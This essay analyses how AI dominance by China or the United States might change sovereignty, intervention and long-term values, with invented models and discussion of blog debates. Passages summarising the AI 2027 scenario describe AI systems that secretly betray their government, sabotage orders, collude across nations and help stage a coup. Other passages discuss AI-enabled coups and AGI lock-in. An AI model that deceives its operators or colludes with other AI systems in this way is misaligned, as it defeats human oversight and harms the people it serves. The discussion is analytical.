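South Korea would first lose some of its freedom in foreign policy. Once American troops had left, no later government could invite them back. Seoul would not receive the Dalai Lama or Taiwanese officials, and would stay silent about Chinese repression. So far, this resembles Finland's position beside the Soviet Union.

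Speech would be restricted more than it was in Finland. The emperors expected correct language from the Korean king and his envoys, but neither knew nor cared what Korean farmers said about them. The Party does care what foreign newspapers, companies and students say about it, and AI would let it monitor them all. A modern tributary order would therefore reach further into society than the old one. It would also be less tolerant of ties to other powers, because Beijing objects to American alliances far more than the emperors objected to Ryukyu's ties to Satsuma. South Koreans would face the restrictions of both a sphere of influence and a tributary order.

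Elections would survive, but with a narrower range of choices. If a party wanted to restore the American alliance, Beijing could deter it without banning it. It could let voters know that access to its best models was under review, and most candidates would drop the idea. Over time, the successful politicians would be the ones Beijing trusted. They would still disagree about pensions and housing, and voters could still vote them out, which people in an empire cannot do.

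The option of leaving the order would be the hardest thing for a subordinate state to recover. Lê Lợi's army fought for ten years to free Vietnam from Ming rule, and the Ming let it go because keeping it wasn't worth another war. A South Korean government that wanted to leave would have to replace the AI systems running its economy, and their supplier would see it doing so.

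## Whether restraint would last under overwhelming power

If China dominated other states through AI but let South Korea keep its elections, that arrangement would last only as long as Beijing was content with deference. China has not tried to govern distant countries, and optimists take this as evidence that it would not do so with more power. Pessimists reply that this restraint is weak evidence because China has never had that much power.

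### The argument from China's record

Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a blog post from 2026, argues that nothing in China's past supports the fear that it would use AI to overthrow Western governments. The post makes these main claims:

- China has never attacked a country that does not border it, and has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means.
- It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. The United States has more than 700 bases and a network of allies in Europe and Asia.
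- It spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, compared with 3.4% for the United States.
- It is the only nuclear power that promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first.
- It has no tradition of ideological crusades. Britain fought slavery overseas at great cost to itself, and the Americans and Soviets interfered in foreign civil wars, but China has rarely done anything similar.

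The first claim is wrong. Zheng He captured a Sri Lankan ruler in 1411, and Chinese troops captured Seoul in January 1951, although South Korea has no land border with China. China's government would say it was defending North Korea after American-led forces had advanced almost to the Chinese border. Mao's government also armed communists in South East Asia who were trying to overthrow their governments. Panickssery's claim that China has hardly ever backed palace coups is better supported.

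The count of bases is out of date. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the Pentagon's finding that a Chinese facility at Ream, in Cambodia, is now operational. Cambodia and China describe it as a joint logistics and training centre. The Week's *China wants PLA bases in Pakistan and Bangladesh?* (2026) quotes the same Pentagon report's list of 20 more countries, from Cuba to Vanuatu, where China has probably considered basing forces. But considering a base is far from having one, and two bases is still a small number.

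The comparison of military budgets is roughly right as a share of GDP, but China's spending is large and growing. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, 7.4% more than the year before. American spending fell by 7.5% to $954 billion, so China's spending rose from less than a third of the American total to more than a third in one year. A low share of GDP would also do little to reassure other countries if China became dominant. If its economy were a hundred times the size of a rival's, the ratio Sytsma uses to mark a severe case, a military budget of 1.7% of GDP would exceed the rival's entire output.

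Panickssery also cites foreign aid as a sign that China keeps to itself, putting it at 0.07% of GDP for China and 1.2% for the United States. The American figure is about five times too high, since American aid was about 0.24% of national income in 2023. The 1.2% was roughly aid's share of the federal budget.

Even when corrected, China's record of restraint is unusual for a great power. China has not fought a major war since 1979. It has very few overseas bases and one treaty ally, and it has not tried to spread its political system since Mao's time. Even the Pentagon, which has reason to emphasise the danger, reports that Beijing remains unwilling to form a defence alliance with Russia.

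### Neighbours, weakness and patience

Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that it relied too heavily on the distinction between neighbours and other countries. A state that attacked only its neighbours could still conquer most of Eurasia, because each conquest would give it new neighbours. China's border with India, for example, runs mostly along Tibet, which Chinese troops took control of in 1950 and 1951. China and India fought a war over the border in 1962.

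Panickssery replies that Tibet, Taiwan and the Indian border are territorial matters and do not threaten the West. That is a reasonable answer for an American who fears a Chinese puppet government in Washington, but not for China's neighbours, who have more to fear and whose experience it leaves out. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the Chinese coast guard boarded a Vietnamese fishing boat in September 2024, injured the crew and confiscated their property. That December, a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannons at one Philippine vessel and sideswiped others that were supporting Filipino fishermen.

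Another objection is that China could not have fought distant wars, because until recently its navy could barely operate far from home. A comparison of how willing two countries are to use force has to allow for what each was able to do. On this view, Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam are a fairly long list for a poor country with a weak navy. But all these conflicts began under Mao or within three years of his death, and China has fought less since then even though it has become far stronger.

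Pessimists can explain that restraint too. Chinese foreign policy after the Cold War followed the advice to "hide your strength, bide your time", a slogan usually attributed to Deng Xiaoping. If both an ambitious China and a contented one would have kept quiet until they were strong, we cannot tell from the quiet years which one we are dealing with. China also grew rich by trading with countries it might otherwise have frightened, so even a purely selfish government would have chosen peace.

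This is a strong objection, but if we applied it to everything China has done, we could learn nothing from the good behaviour of any state that might one day be stronger. Conduct is more informative where a country could have acted aggressively without much risk. China has been vastly stronger than Nepal for decades. In 2005 it sold arms to Nepal's king, who was fighting Maoist rebels. When the Maoists won an election in 2008 and the monarchy ended, China worked with the new republic. It has since pressed Nepal to restrict Tibetan exiles, but has not interfered in the country's elections. In Bhutan, which held its first parliamentary elections in 2008, China has built villages on land that Bhutan claims.

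These two cases suggest that China wants territory and silence about Tibet more than it wants to decide how its small neighbours govern themselves. They are imperfect tests, because India would have objected strongly to a Chinese takeover of either country.

#### The United States in 1895

In a counterargument added to the post, Panickssery argued that rich and powerful countries become aggressive however passive they once seemed, and that China has had limited ambitions only because it lacked the means for larger ones. The example was the United States. In 1895 a European could have dismissed American industrialisation because the country had an army of fewer than 30,000 men and had barely left its own continent. In 1898 the United States defeated Spain, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and annexed Hawaii.

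However, as one reader pointed out, the United States looked harmless in 1895 only to Europeans. It took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and fought Native American nations for a century. In 1893, its marines landed in Honolulu while American residents overthrew Hawaii's queen. A European who had asked Mexicans about the United States would have been much less surprised by its expansion in 1898.

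A rising power's treatment of its neighbours may be a better guide to its later conduct than its treatment of distant countries. China has disputed territory with its neighbours, imposed trade sanctions on them and demanded their silence. But in most of the neighbours it recognises as separate countries, Beijing has not chosen the form of government since Mao died.

### Do aims grow with power?

The 1895 argument belongs to realism, a school of thought that explains what states do mainly by how much power they and their rivals have. Realists think each state tries to become as strong as it can because no world government protects it from other states and it can't be sure of their intentions. On this view, a dominant state has less reason to expand than a merely strong one, because nobody could threaten it.

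A growing power might also expand for reasons other than fear. As a country grows richer, more of its citizens and companies go abroad, and it gains the means to solve problems it used to put up with. In 2011 China had to evacuate about 35,000 citizens from Libya when war broke out. It opened its base in Djibouti six years later. The Department of War expects this pattern to continue. It says China's military focuses on the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and calls it "logical" that a richer China should build a force that can operate worldwide. The department's own budget depends partly on such forecasts, but China's announced defence budget has in fact nearly doubled since 2013.

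Some powerful states have held back even when no rival forced them to. In September 1991, while the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Philippine Senate refused to renew the treaty for Subic Bay, one of the largest American bases overseas. The United States had just won a war in Iraq and no longer had a serious rival, yet it withdrew the following year. The Ming ended Zheng He's voyages in the 1430s, although no foreign navy had forced them to.

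The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, a more famous counterexample, shows little about what a state does when nobody can resist it. The United States did not use the bomb to bring down the Soviet government, but it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. An ultimatum to Moscow could have started another enormous war.

These cases suggest that power makes intervention more likely but does not determine what a state will want. The United States treated its conquests of 1898 differently from the start. It annexed the Philippines but gave Cuba formal independence, keeping a right to intervene there. This difference is hard to explain by power alone, since both were too weak to resist.

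### AI makes control cheaper and the ruler safer

AI could make intervention more or less likely, because it would make foreigners easier to control but also weaken one of the main reasons for controlling them.

Controlling another country has been hard mostly because it takes so many people. In 2006 the US Army's counterinsurgency manual suggested at least about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. South Korea has almost 52 million people, so an occupier would need about a million soldiers and police, which is half the size of China's active armed forces. They would need food, housing and pay for years, and some would die. Wealth and technology have not removed this problem. The American economy was more than a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, but the United States withdrew in 2021 after 20 years because it was no longer willing to keep soldiers there.

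Anthropic argues that powerful AI may make repression possible without human enforcers, and this applies as much to an occupied city as to a Chinese one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could fully replace military personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. The paper is about people who seize power in their own country, but drones that would fire on a crowd in Beijing would also fire on one in Seoul. They would not desert, and no parents would grieve when they were destroyed. Software could also read a conquered country's messages and find the organisers of a revolt before it began.

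The same technology would protect the ruler at home, so fear of contagion would be a weaker motive for attacking foreign democracies.

This assumes that the ruler can trust the AI. AI 2027, a fictional forecast that a small group of AI researchers and writers published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, China's leaders hand much of their security to an AI that secretly does not care about China. When protests break out around 2030, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress the protests. A ruler who worried about this would be less afraid of foreign elections and more afraid of foreign hackers and rival AI systems.

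#### A worked example

A simple model makes it easier to see how these effects combine. Suppose that a ruler will take control of a foreign democracy if

pL + E > C

Here p is the chance that the democracy's example will set off a successful revolt at home unless the ruler intervenes, and L is what the ruler would lose in that revolt. E is the value of what the ruler can extract from the democracy by controlling it, and C is the cost of taking and keeping control.

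All the numbers in this example are invented. Let L, the harm to an autocrat of losing power, be 1,000, because that would be a disaster for him, and let E, the value of what the other country has to offer, be 5. Before AI, p, the chance of losing power that intervening would remove, is 2%, and C, the cost of intervening, is 50. The expected gain from intervening is 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25, only half the cost, so the ruler stays out. After AI, surveillance has cut p to 0.1% and machines have cut C to 5. The gain is now 0.001 × 1,000 + 5 = 6, just above the cost, so the ruler intervenes. But if the country has less to offer and E is only 2, the gain is 3 and the ruler stays out.

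| Situation | Fear of contagion (pL) | Gain extracted (E) | Cost (C) | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5 | 50 | No |
| AI has made only the ruler safer | 1 | 5 | 50 | No |
| AI has made only control abroad cheaper | 20 | 5 | 5 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| AI has done both | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes, narrowly |
| AI has done both, but there is little to extract | 1 | 2 | 5 | No |

The danger is greatest if the ruler can already control foreigners easily but still fears revolt, so it matters whether the technology to prevent revolt arrives before the technology to control other countries. Chinese police already use AI widely at home, and no country has an army of robots that could occupy another, which suggests that the ruler may become safer from revolt first. But the ruler's behavior depends on how likely the ruler thinks a revolt is, and old fears may outlast the danger.

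In the model, the motive also changes. Fear accounts for 20 of the 25 points of gain before AI but only 1 of 6 afterwards, so the decision then depends mainly on what the ruler wants from other countries. AI could change that too, because foreign workers would be worth less to a country whose machines did most of the work, while minerals, energy and places to build data centres might be worth more. A ruler who hated mockery might also highly value silencing it.

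The ruler could also threaten the other state, which may serve him better than either option considered so far. Suppose that a threat loses him 1 point but gains him 4 of the 5 points that full control would yield, leaving him 3 points better off. Full control gains him 6 points and loses him 5, leaving him only 1 point better off, so he would rather have an obedient democracy than a conquered one. If p is still 2%, however, full control leaves him 20 points better off, because it also removes the example that frightens him. On these numbers, the ruler settles for deference unless he is frightened enough to impose his own choice of regime.

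### When small preferences decide

One reader replied to Panickssery that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence could take over the world "near-costlessly", and so obviously would. In terms of the model, C would be close to zero, and even a tiny gain would justify intervention. The reader is right that the cost of intervention would no longer protect anyone. But a takeover doesn't obviously follow, because the ruler would also lose almost nothing by leaving other countries alone. A ruler who already had everything he needed would stay out if he cared even slightly about other nations' independence, or found governing foreigners even slightly tiresome.

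If the ruler would lose little either way, his own wishes matter more than they do now. Xi Jinping, who is 73, has great power but still needs generals, officials and police officers to carry out his orders. Erickson's summary of the Pentagon report mentions widespread removals of senior officers, which suggests that he does not trust all of the people he relies on. AI could let him or a successor rule without relying on people to carry out orders. AI 2027 says that if a dictator replaced even his loyalists with AI, "only the dictator's whims would matter".

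An autocrat who does not depend on supporters could have one less reason to exploit other countries, since he would not need foreign wealth to reward those supporters. But nobody would be in a position to talk him out of a personal project. He might want to be remembered as the man who unified Asia, or to punish a country that had humiliated him. The Yongle Emperor invaded Vietnam after an ambush enraged him. Another ruler might be absorbed in science or his own health and barely think about South Korea.

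Succession makes restraint harder to count on, because other countries stay free only if every ruler refrains. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each ruler has a 10% chance of deciding to impose regimes on other countries, whatever his predecessors did. The chance that five rulers in a row will all refrain is about 59%, and for ten it is about 35%. A later ruler could withdraw, as the Ming did from Vietnam, but the Ming withdrew after losing an army there, and the people conquered by a dominant state could not inflict such a defeat.

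The calculation is crude, because rulers learn from each other and choose their successors. The first dominant ruler might also instruct his AI systems to enforce his policy after his death, which could preserve either restraint or empire. But even a sincere promise by one ruler is a weak guarantee over a century.

### Policing other countries' AI

Even a ruler with no interest in other countries' politics would have to worry about those countries' AI programmes. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want their country to reach AGI first what they would do next. The winner could try to wreck rival programmes by hacking, bomb them, persuade their owners to stop by sharing the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth while the others caught up. Gwern addresses the question to Americans, but China would face the same choice if it won.

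Any ruler would find it hard to justify doing nothing about foreign AI programmes. Surveillance of Chinese citizens would not make a laboratory in California or Seoul less dangerous. If an unsupervised foreign programme had a 1% chance of ending the ruler's dominance, and he would again lose 1,000 points, stopping it would be worth 10 points to him. The worked example deducts only 5 points for full control after AI, and inspections would presumably require a smaller deduction.

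Beijing could require other countries to register their advanced chips, admit inspectors to their data centres and keep their models below a fixed level of ability. South Korea would attract particular attention, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Its voters could still choose their president and their tax rates, but no president could build AI good enough to defend the country, and Chinese inspectors would have free access to its most important companies.

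A dominant state is therefore unlikely to leave other countries entirely alone, whatever its traditions. Washington already restricts China's AI industry through export controls, and Anthropic wants it to use them to lock in the American lead. These controls do not aim to change who governs China, and when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it left Saddam Hussein in power. But policing a technology can lead to regime change. The United States invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam in 2003, largely on the mistaken belief that he still had weapons programmes. If a dominant China stopped trusting South Korea's government to enforce limits on AI, it would have a reason to replace that government.

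Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents an alternative from the team behind AI 2027: the United States and China would regulate AI jointly, so neither would have to police the other alone. But they would need to agree while each could still harm the other, because a state that was already dominant would have much less reason to accept limits on its own AI.

### Whether a democracy would behave differently

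Most of these pressures do not depend on the winner's political system. A dominant United States would also find intervention easier and worry about foreign AI. AI 2027 describes how it might respond. In the ending where American developers slow down to make their AI safe, the president still chooses a strategy towards China that the scenario calls "We win, they lose". American cyberattacks slow China's AI programme by 40%. The two countries' AI systems then negotiate a treaty, and China's AI secretly agrees to let the Americans replace the Chinese government with a puppet state.

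In this scenario, protests start in China in 2030, and AI systems on both sides help turn them into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that they have been planning for years. Democratic elections follow. Similar events happen in other countries, and most of the world joins a government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. A democracy thus imposes regimes on a larger scale than any historical empire did.

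Panickssery cites AI 2027 as evidence that Americans, not the Chinese, are thinking about overthrowing their rival, but mistakenly places the overthrow in the ending where the United States races ahead. In that ending, the American AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. The mistake does not affect the point. AI 2027 is fiction, and it stresses that it is a forecast and does not endorse many of the choices it depicts. But it still shows that a group of mostly American researchers found it plausible that their own country would do to China what Americans fear China would do to them.

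On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The opposition's published tallies showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had easily won the 2024 presidential election, but Washington did not install him. It worked instead with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president. Time's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026) describes the change in its title. La Verdad's *Rodríguez* (2026) reports that in June she called Maduro's capture a turning point and said that relations with the United States were on the right path.

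Runrun.es' *Claves* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has supervised Venezuela's public administration since the operation. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) includes the generals and American sanctions in its account of who has power there. *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) reports that by September Washington considered the country not yet ready for democratic elections. On 9 November President Trump said that the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela and that elections would happen at some point, but gave no date, according to *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela* (Mendoza, 2026).

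In Venezuela, the United States, a democracy, used force to remove an autocrat and then governed through his deputy. Selectorate theory predicts this of a hegemon that wants a compliant client, whatever the hegemon's own political system. Because Washington decides who may rule, the arrangement looks more like an empire than a sphere of influence, but it has lasted less than a year, which is too short to call it an empire. It is also a single case, and the United States did not replace a working democracy, since Venezuela was already an autocracy.

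The winner's political system could still affect what happens after an intervention. American voters will choose a new president in 2028, who could hold elections in Venezuela or withdraw. Until then, journalists and members of Congress can publicly attack the policy, whereas a critic of a similar operation in China would probably go to prison. American governments have also sometimes left working democracies behind, as in Japan, which the Chinese Communist Party has never done.

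AI could weaken some of these restraints. American voters have turned against foreign wars largely because American soldiers were dying in them, and they would have less reason to object to a war fought by machines. American democracy might also not survive the victory. AI 2027 describes a committee of officials and technology executives that controls the most powerful AI and could either give up that power or use it to rule indefinitely. If the committee kept the power, Americans would lose their say over what the United States did next.

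## How much the winner's values matter for the long-term future

Most comparisons of a dominant China with a dominant United States look a few decades ahead, but some philosophers and AI researchers look millions of years ahead. Many of them are longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, because almost everyone who will ever live may not have been born yet. A longtermist would consider the end of elections in Seoul a tragedy, but would think it mattered most if it changed how well people live for the rest of history.

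In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses a calculation to explain why the quality of the future deserves attention as well as human survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives is 10% as good as the best it could realistically achieve. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as realistically possible, while leaving the threats in place, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

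These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views, but they are guesses. He also accepts that improving the future may be much harder than saving it. One might also doubt that anything we do now will matter in a million years, since every past empire has fallen and every ruling ideology has changed. A victory for China or the United States would matter for that long only if AI made it possible to prevent such changes.

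### What lock-in would require

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, defines it by a drop in uncertainty, with many outcomes possible before a certain moment and far fewer afterwards. Society can still change after that moment. For example, a Chinese hegemon could change its form of government several times, and its victory would still have a lasting effect if that victory ruled out most of the futures that an American victory would have allowed.

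Rulers have failed to achieve this because they died, could not choose what their successors would believe, and left behind laws that other people could reinterpret. MacAskill describes how a hegemon with AGI could make a constitution last:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the police and the armed forces, or builds military and police AI that obeys the constitution.
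3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

The plan depends heavily on the first step, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AGI a complicated goal. If the training went slightly wrong, the other steps would preserve the mistake.

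A dictator might not need a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their future citizens, most of whom would probably be AIs, to approve of the regime. Such a state would not need to watch its people, because its rulers would know that no one would rebel.

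The ruler would also have to avoid disruption from revolts, new inventions and foreign rivals. Dominance over other states would deal with the rivals. But a state could last without dominance if defence became much easier than attack, since each country could then lock in its own system within its borders.

Lock-in could happen in stages. A government that was sure of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the decisive moment may come well before anybody has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, which would leave most of it in place. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

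### Life under a permanent Party

In April 2025, Tomás B. asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* why so many people assumed that an American AGI would be better for the world than a Chinese one. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, October 2025) is one of the fullest answers. OscarD works on international AI governance, claims no special expertise on China, and mostly judges a future by how well the people in it live. Anybody who thinks, like Pettit, that freedom from domination matters apart from welfare will judge a CCP-dominated future more harshly than OscarD does.

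OscarD begins with three common complaints about the Party, and argues that each counts for less over the long run than it seems to.

The Party persecutes Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities. OscarD calls this deeply tragic, but expects almost everybody in a future under the Party to be culturally Han Chinese, because minorities would have assimilated, perhaps under brutal pressure, or would have had little part in settling space and creating digital minds. The suffering of minorities this century would then be a tiny part of the total. This argument is uncomfortable because it makes persecution count for less the more completely it succeeds. It also assumes a foreign policy in which China takes most of the world's future for itself, since most people alive today are not Han Chinese.

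The Party also restricts what everyone in China can say and do. OscarD suggests the Party might relax these restrictions if everybody knew no revolt could succeed. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less need to punish people for their opinions. OscarD is far from confident about this, since secure autocracies have rarely loosened their control, and the freedom to say things that can't change anything may not be worth much.

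Finally, centrally planned economies have been worse at innovation than market economies. Superintelligent AI might process information well enough for planning to compete with markets, and it should at least prevent another disaster like Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions of people starved.

OscarD therefore expects average welfare under the Party to be fairly high. A reader, Arepo, found some support in the World Happiness Report, where people in China rated their lives 5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.0 in South Korea and 6.7 in Taiwan. But the Chinese rating comes from people whose rulers still need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. OscarD acknowledges that the state might look after people less well once they had no economic use and no vote, but thinks the Party would probably still share the benefits of AI with them.

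OscarD thinks the main harm would be the loss of moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD thinks most of these changes began in the West. The best possible future may depend on similar changes that we can't yet imagine, for example in how we treat digital minds. Liberal societies let people argue for strange ideas, and a Party that controls debate would probably miss many of the good ones. OscarD blames the system of government for this more than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal. A future under the Party could therefore be pleasant but only a small fraction as good as it might have been.

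### Is the West a better bet?

A reader called titotal objected that the essay treats the Party's present values as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century. OscarD replied that AI could be used to prevent further changes. Both points can be true. Deng Xiaoping could abandon Mao's policies because Mao had died, and Mao might have stopped him had he been immortal. So much would depend on who led the Party when lock-in became possible. In the replies to Tomás B., Jackson Wagner argued that the United States has an advantage because its elections would give it several chances to change direction before then.

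OscarD's account of moral progress is easier to challenge. When a reader asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, OscarD admitted that the claim was largely an impression. Joseph Chu pointed out that followers of Mohism, a Chinese school of thought more than 2,000 years old, judged actions by their consequences for everyone, much as utilitarians do. OscarD had also mentioned China's low rate of charitable giving, without putting much weight on it. Chu explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do the work that Western charities do.

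Another problem with judging progress by our own standards is that people who grew up with modern Western values were bound to see history as progress towards them, a point made in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, people might now see history as a long escape from individualism. The record is also mixed by OscarD's own standards, since factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

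#### The survey on eternal punishment

Wei Dai replied to OscarD that the West has also produced moral ideas that OscarD would presumably hate, such as the belief that some people deserve to suffer forever. In February 2026 David Althaus responded with results from a survey in several countries, in which roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment. The main measure counted people only if they agreed with the question about hell, chose "forever" from 11 possible lengths of punishment, and said that at least 1% of people deserved it.

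Wei Dai doubted the survey data because one table seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Althaus explained that the table covered all 2,980 people sampled, including those who had failed attention checks. Among the thousand or so who passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 10% of people deserved it. Wei Dai replied that such a large difference suggested Chinese participants had answered less carefully, so even the filtered answers might be less reliable. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, said that someone clicking at random would be very unlikely to meet all the conditions, and that removing the filters barely affected the main result.

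Harris seems to be right about random clicking. If half the answers to the hell question counted as agreement, a random clicker would meet all the conditions at most 0.5 × 1/11 of the time, or about 4.5%. That is lower than either country's figure, so random clicking would make the Chinese share look too small. But "forever" was the last option, and someone who lazily picked the last answer to every question might well qualify. In any case, a gap of a few points between two populations is weak evidence of what a particular ruler would do.

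#### Differences within countries

*Beating China to ASI*, a December 2025 blog post, argues that which person rules could matter far more than which country wins. If one person controlled a superintelligence strong enough to conquer the world, the most important question would be whether that person was a psychopath. A ruler who wasn't one would mostly use the power to help people, having little to fear and giving up very little by being generous. The post describes Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan as fairly non-psychopathic, but finds the current leaders of China and the United States not very reassuring.

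Deng is a less reassuring example than the post suggests, since he backed the 1989 crackdown that killed hundreds of protesters, and possibly more. MacAskill is also less hopeful than the post about absolute rulers, because people who fight their way to the top are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

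Even if potential rulers vary widely within each country, one country can be more likely than another to produce a cruel one. If the chance of getting a cruel ruler were 10% in the United States and 20% in China, most rulers in both countries would be tolerable, but the risk would be twice as high if China won. Nobody knows the real figures, and the American one would probably rise if American democracy broke down.

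### Whether reflection would bring values together

The winner's values would matter much less if any ruler, given enough time and superintelligent advice, would discover what is good and want to bring it about. Forethought was surprised by how many people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed this could happen even under a global dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely.

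People today agree on the value of things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, they could pursue their different purposes much further, and the outcomes they want may then differ far more. For example, somebody who cares only about pleasure might want to fill the universe with minds in constant bliss, while somebody who cares about satisfying people's preferences might find those minds almost worthless.

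Advice from AI may not improve a ruler's values much, because rulers tend to choose advisers who share their aims. The Chinese Communist Party could ask its AI how to put Xi Jinping Thought into practice for the next thousand years, and never ask whether it should. Even a ruler who did ask might dislike the answer, since moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are no moral truths, people who start with different values have no particular reason to end up agreeing.

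Extreme wealth would not necessarily make rulers generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that altruism would probably take a larger share of spending in a very rich world, but today's billionaires give little. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. A ruler could also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as owning more galaxies than anybody else.

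All of these problems would affect an American winner too. They weaken the idea that Western values are the right ones to lock in, but they support OscarD's preference for a society in which many different values survive, because it is safer to have many people looking for the right values if nobody can be trusted to find them alone.

### Trade between value systems

People who never agree on values can still make deals. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of present-day life spread across the Milky Way, and a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the utilitarians have the others, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade, and think it is the most likely route to a future with at least half the value of the best feasible one.

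The same people could also share resources. If one group wants minds to be happy and another wants them to be wise, they could create minds that are both. A minority that cared about the suffering of digital minds could pay everybody else to treat those minds well, which might not be expensive.

A longtermist has a reason to care how a dominant China would treat other countries, because those countries might bargain for things China does not value. Suppose Beijing did not care about the welfare of digital minds but South Koreans did. A self-governing South Korea that owned even 1% of the world's resources could offer Beijing some of them in return for treating digital minds better. If Beijing had chosen the government in Seoul, there might be nobody left to make that offer. Deference to Beijing would be less of an obstacle than a government Beijing had chosen, as long as weaker states kept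 property that China would not simply take.

Several things could still prevent such trades:

- **Concentrated power.** A handful of rulers are unlikely to include anybody with the right values, and everyone else has nothing to trade.
- **Competing uses.** If two groups both want every available resource, for purposes that they can't combine, neither gains much from a deal. Worshippers of two rival gods are an example.
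- **Bans.** A majority could forbid something that a minority values highly, even if it would lose little by allowing it.
- **Threats.** A ruler who did not care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who did care handed over their resources.

Threats are the most worrying, because even a few, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of good. They also complicate the case for spreading power widely, since having more independent states means more possible trading partners but also more governments that could make threats. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, it would achieve less than 1% of its potential. He now puts the figure at 5–10%, largely because of arguments like these.

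### The hegemon's share

A simple formula connects these arguments to foreign policy. Let s be the share of all resources whose use the hegemon decides. Let x be how much good each unit of those resources does in its hands, compared with 1 in the hands of others. The total value of the future is then

V = sx + (1 − s)

Suppose x is 0.3, so resources do 30% as much good under the hegemon as elsewhere. If the hegemon controls 95% of resources, the total is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.335. If it controls half, the total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65.

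China might move from one case to the other through its treatment of other states. Suppose it owned half of the world's resources, and other countries owned the rest. If it let them govern themselves and decide how to use what they had, s would stay at 0.5. If it installed obedient rulers in countries that held nine-tenths of the remainder, s would rise to 0.95, and the value of the future would fall by almost half. How much this matters depends on what China would do with its share:

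| Value of the hegemon's future (x) | Total if it controls half | Total if it controls 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9: almost as good as elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.3: pleasant, but with much less moral progress | 0.65 | 0.335 |
| −0.5: cruel | 0.25 | −0.425 |

Imposing Chinese rule on everybody would make little difference to the total value of the future if that rule would be nearly as good as any other, but if it would be cruel, imposing it could turn a future that is good on balance into one that is worse than no future at all.

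The 1 in the formula stands for the value of the future other countries would achieve, which may be far from ideal. If they would achieve 10% of the best feasible future, a figure near the top of MacAskill's range, the totals of 0.65 and 0.335 become 6.5% and 3.35% of the best. Restraint still nearly doubles the value of the future, but in both cases more than 90% of the possible value is lost.

#### Almost everything is elsewhere

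If we count only Earth's resources, then, a hegemon that left other countries alone would preserve much of the future's value. But the Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Suppose China left every other country all of its land, minerals and sunlight, and used its lead in AI and robotics to capture the rest of the Sun's output. It would have more than 99.9999999% of the solar system's energy. With x at 0.3, the total value of the future would be almost exactly 0.3, and conquering every other country as well would hardly change it.

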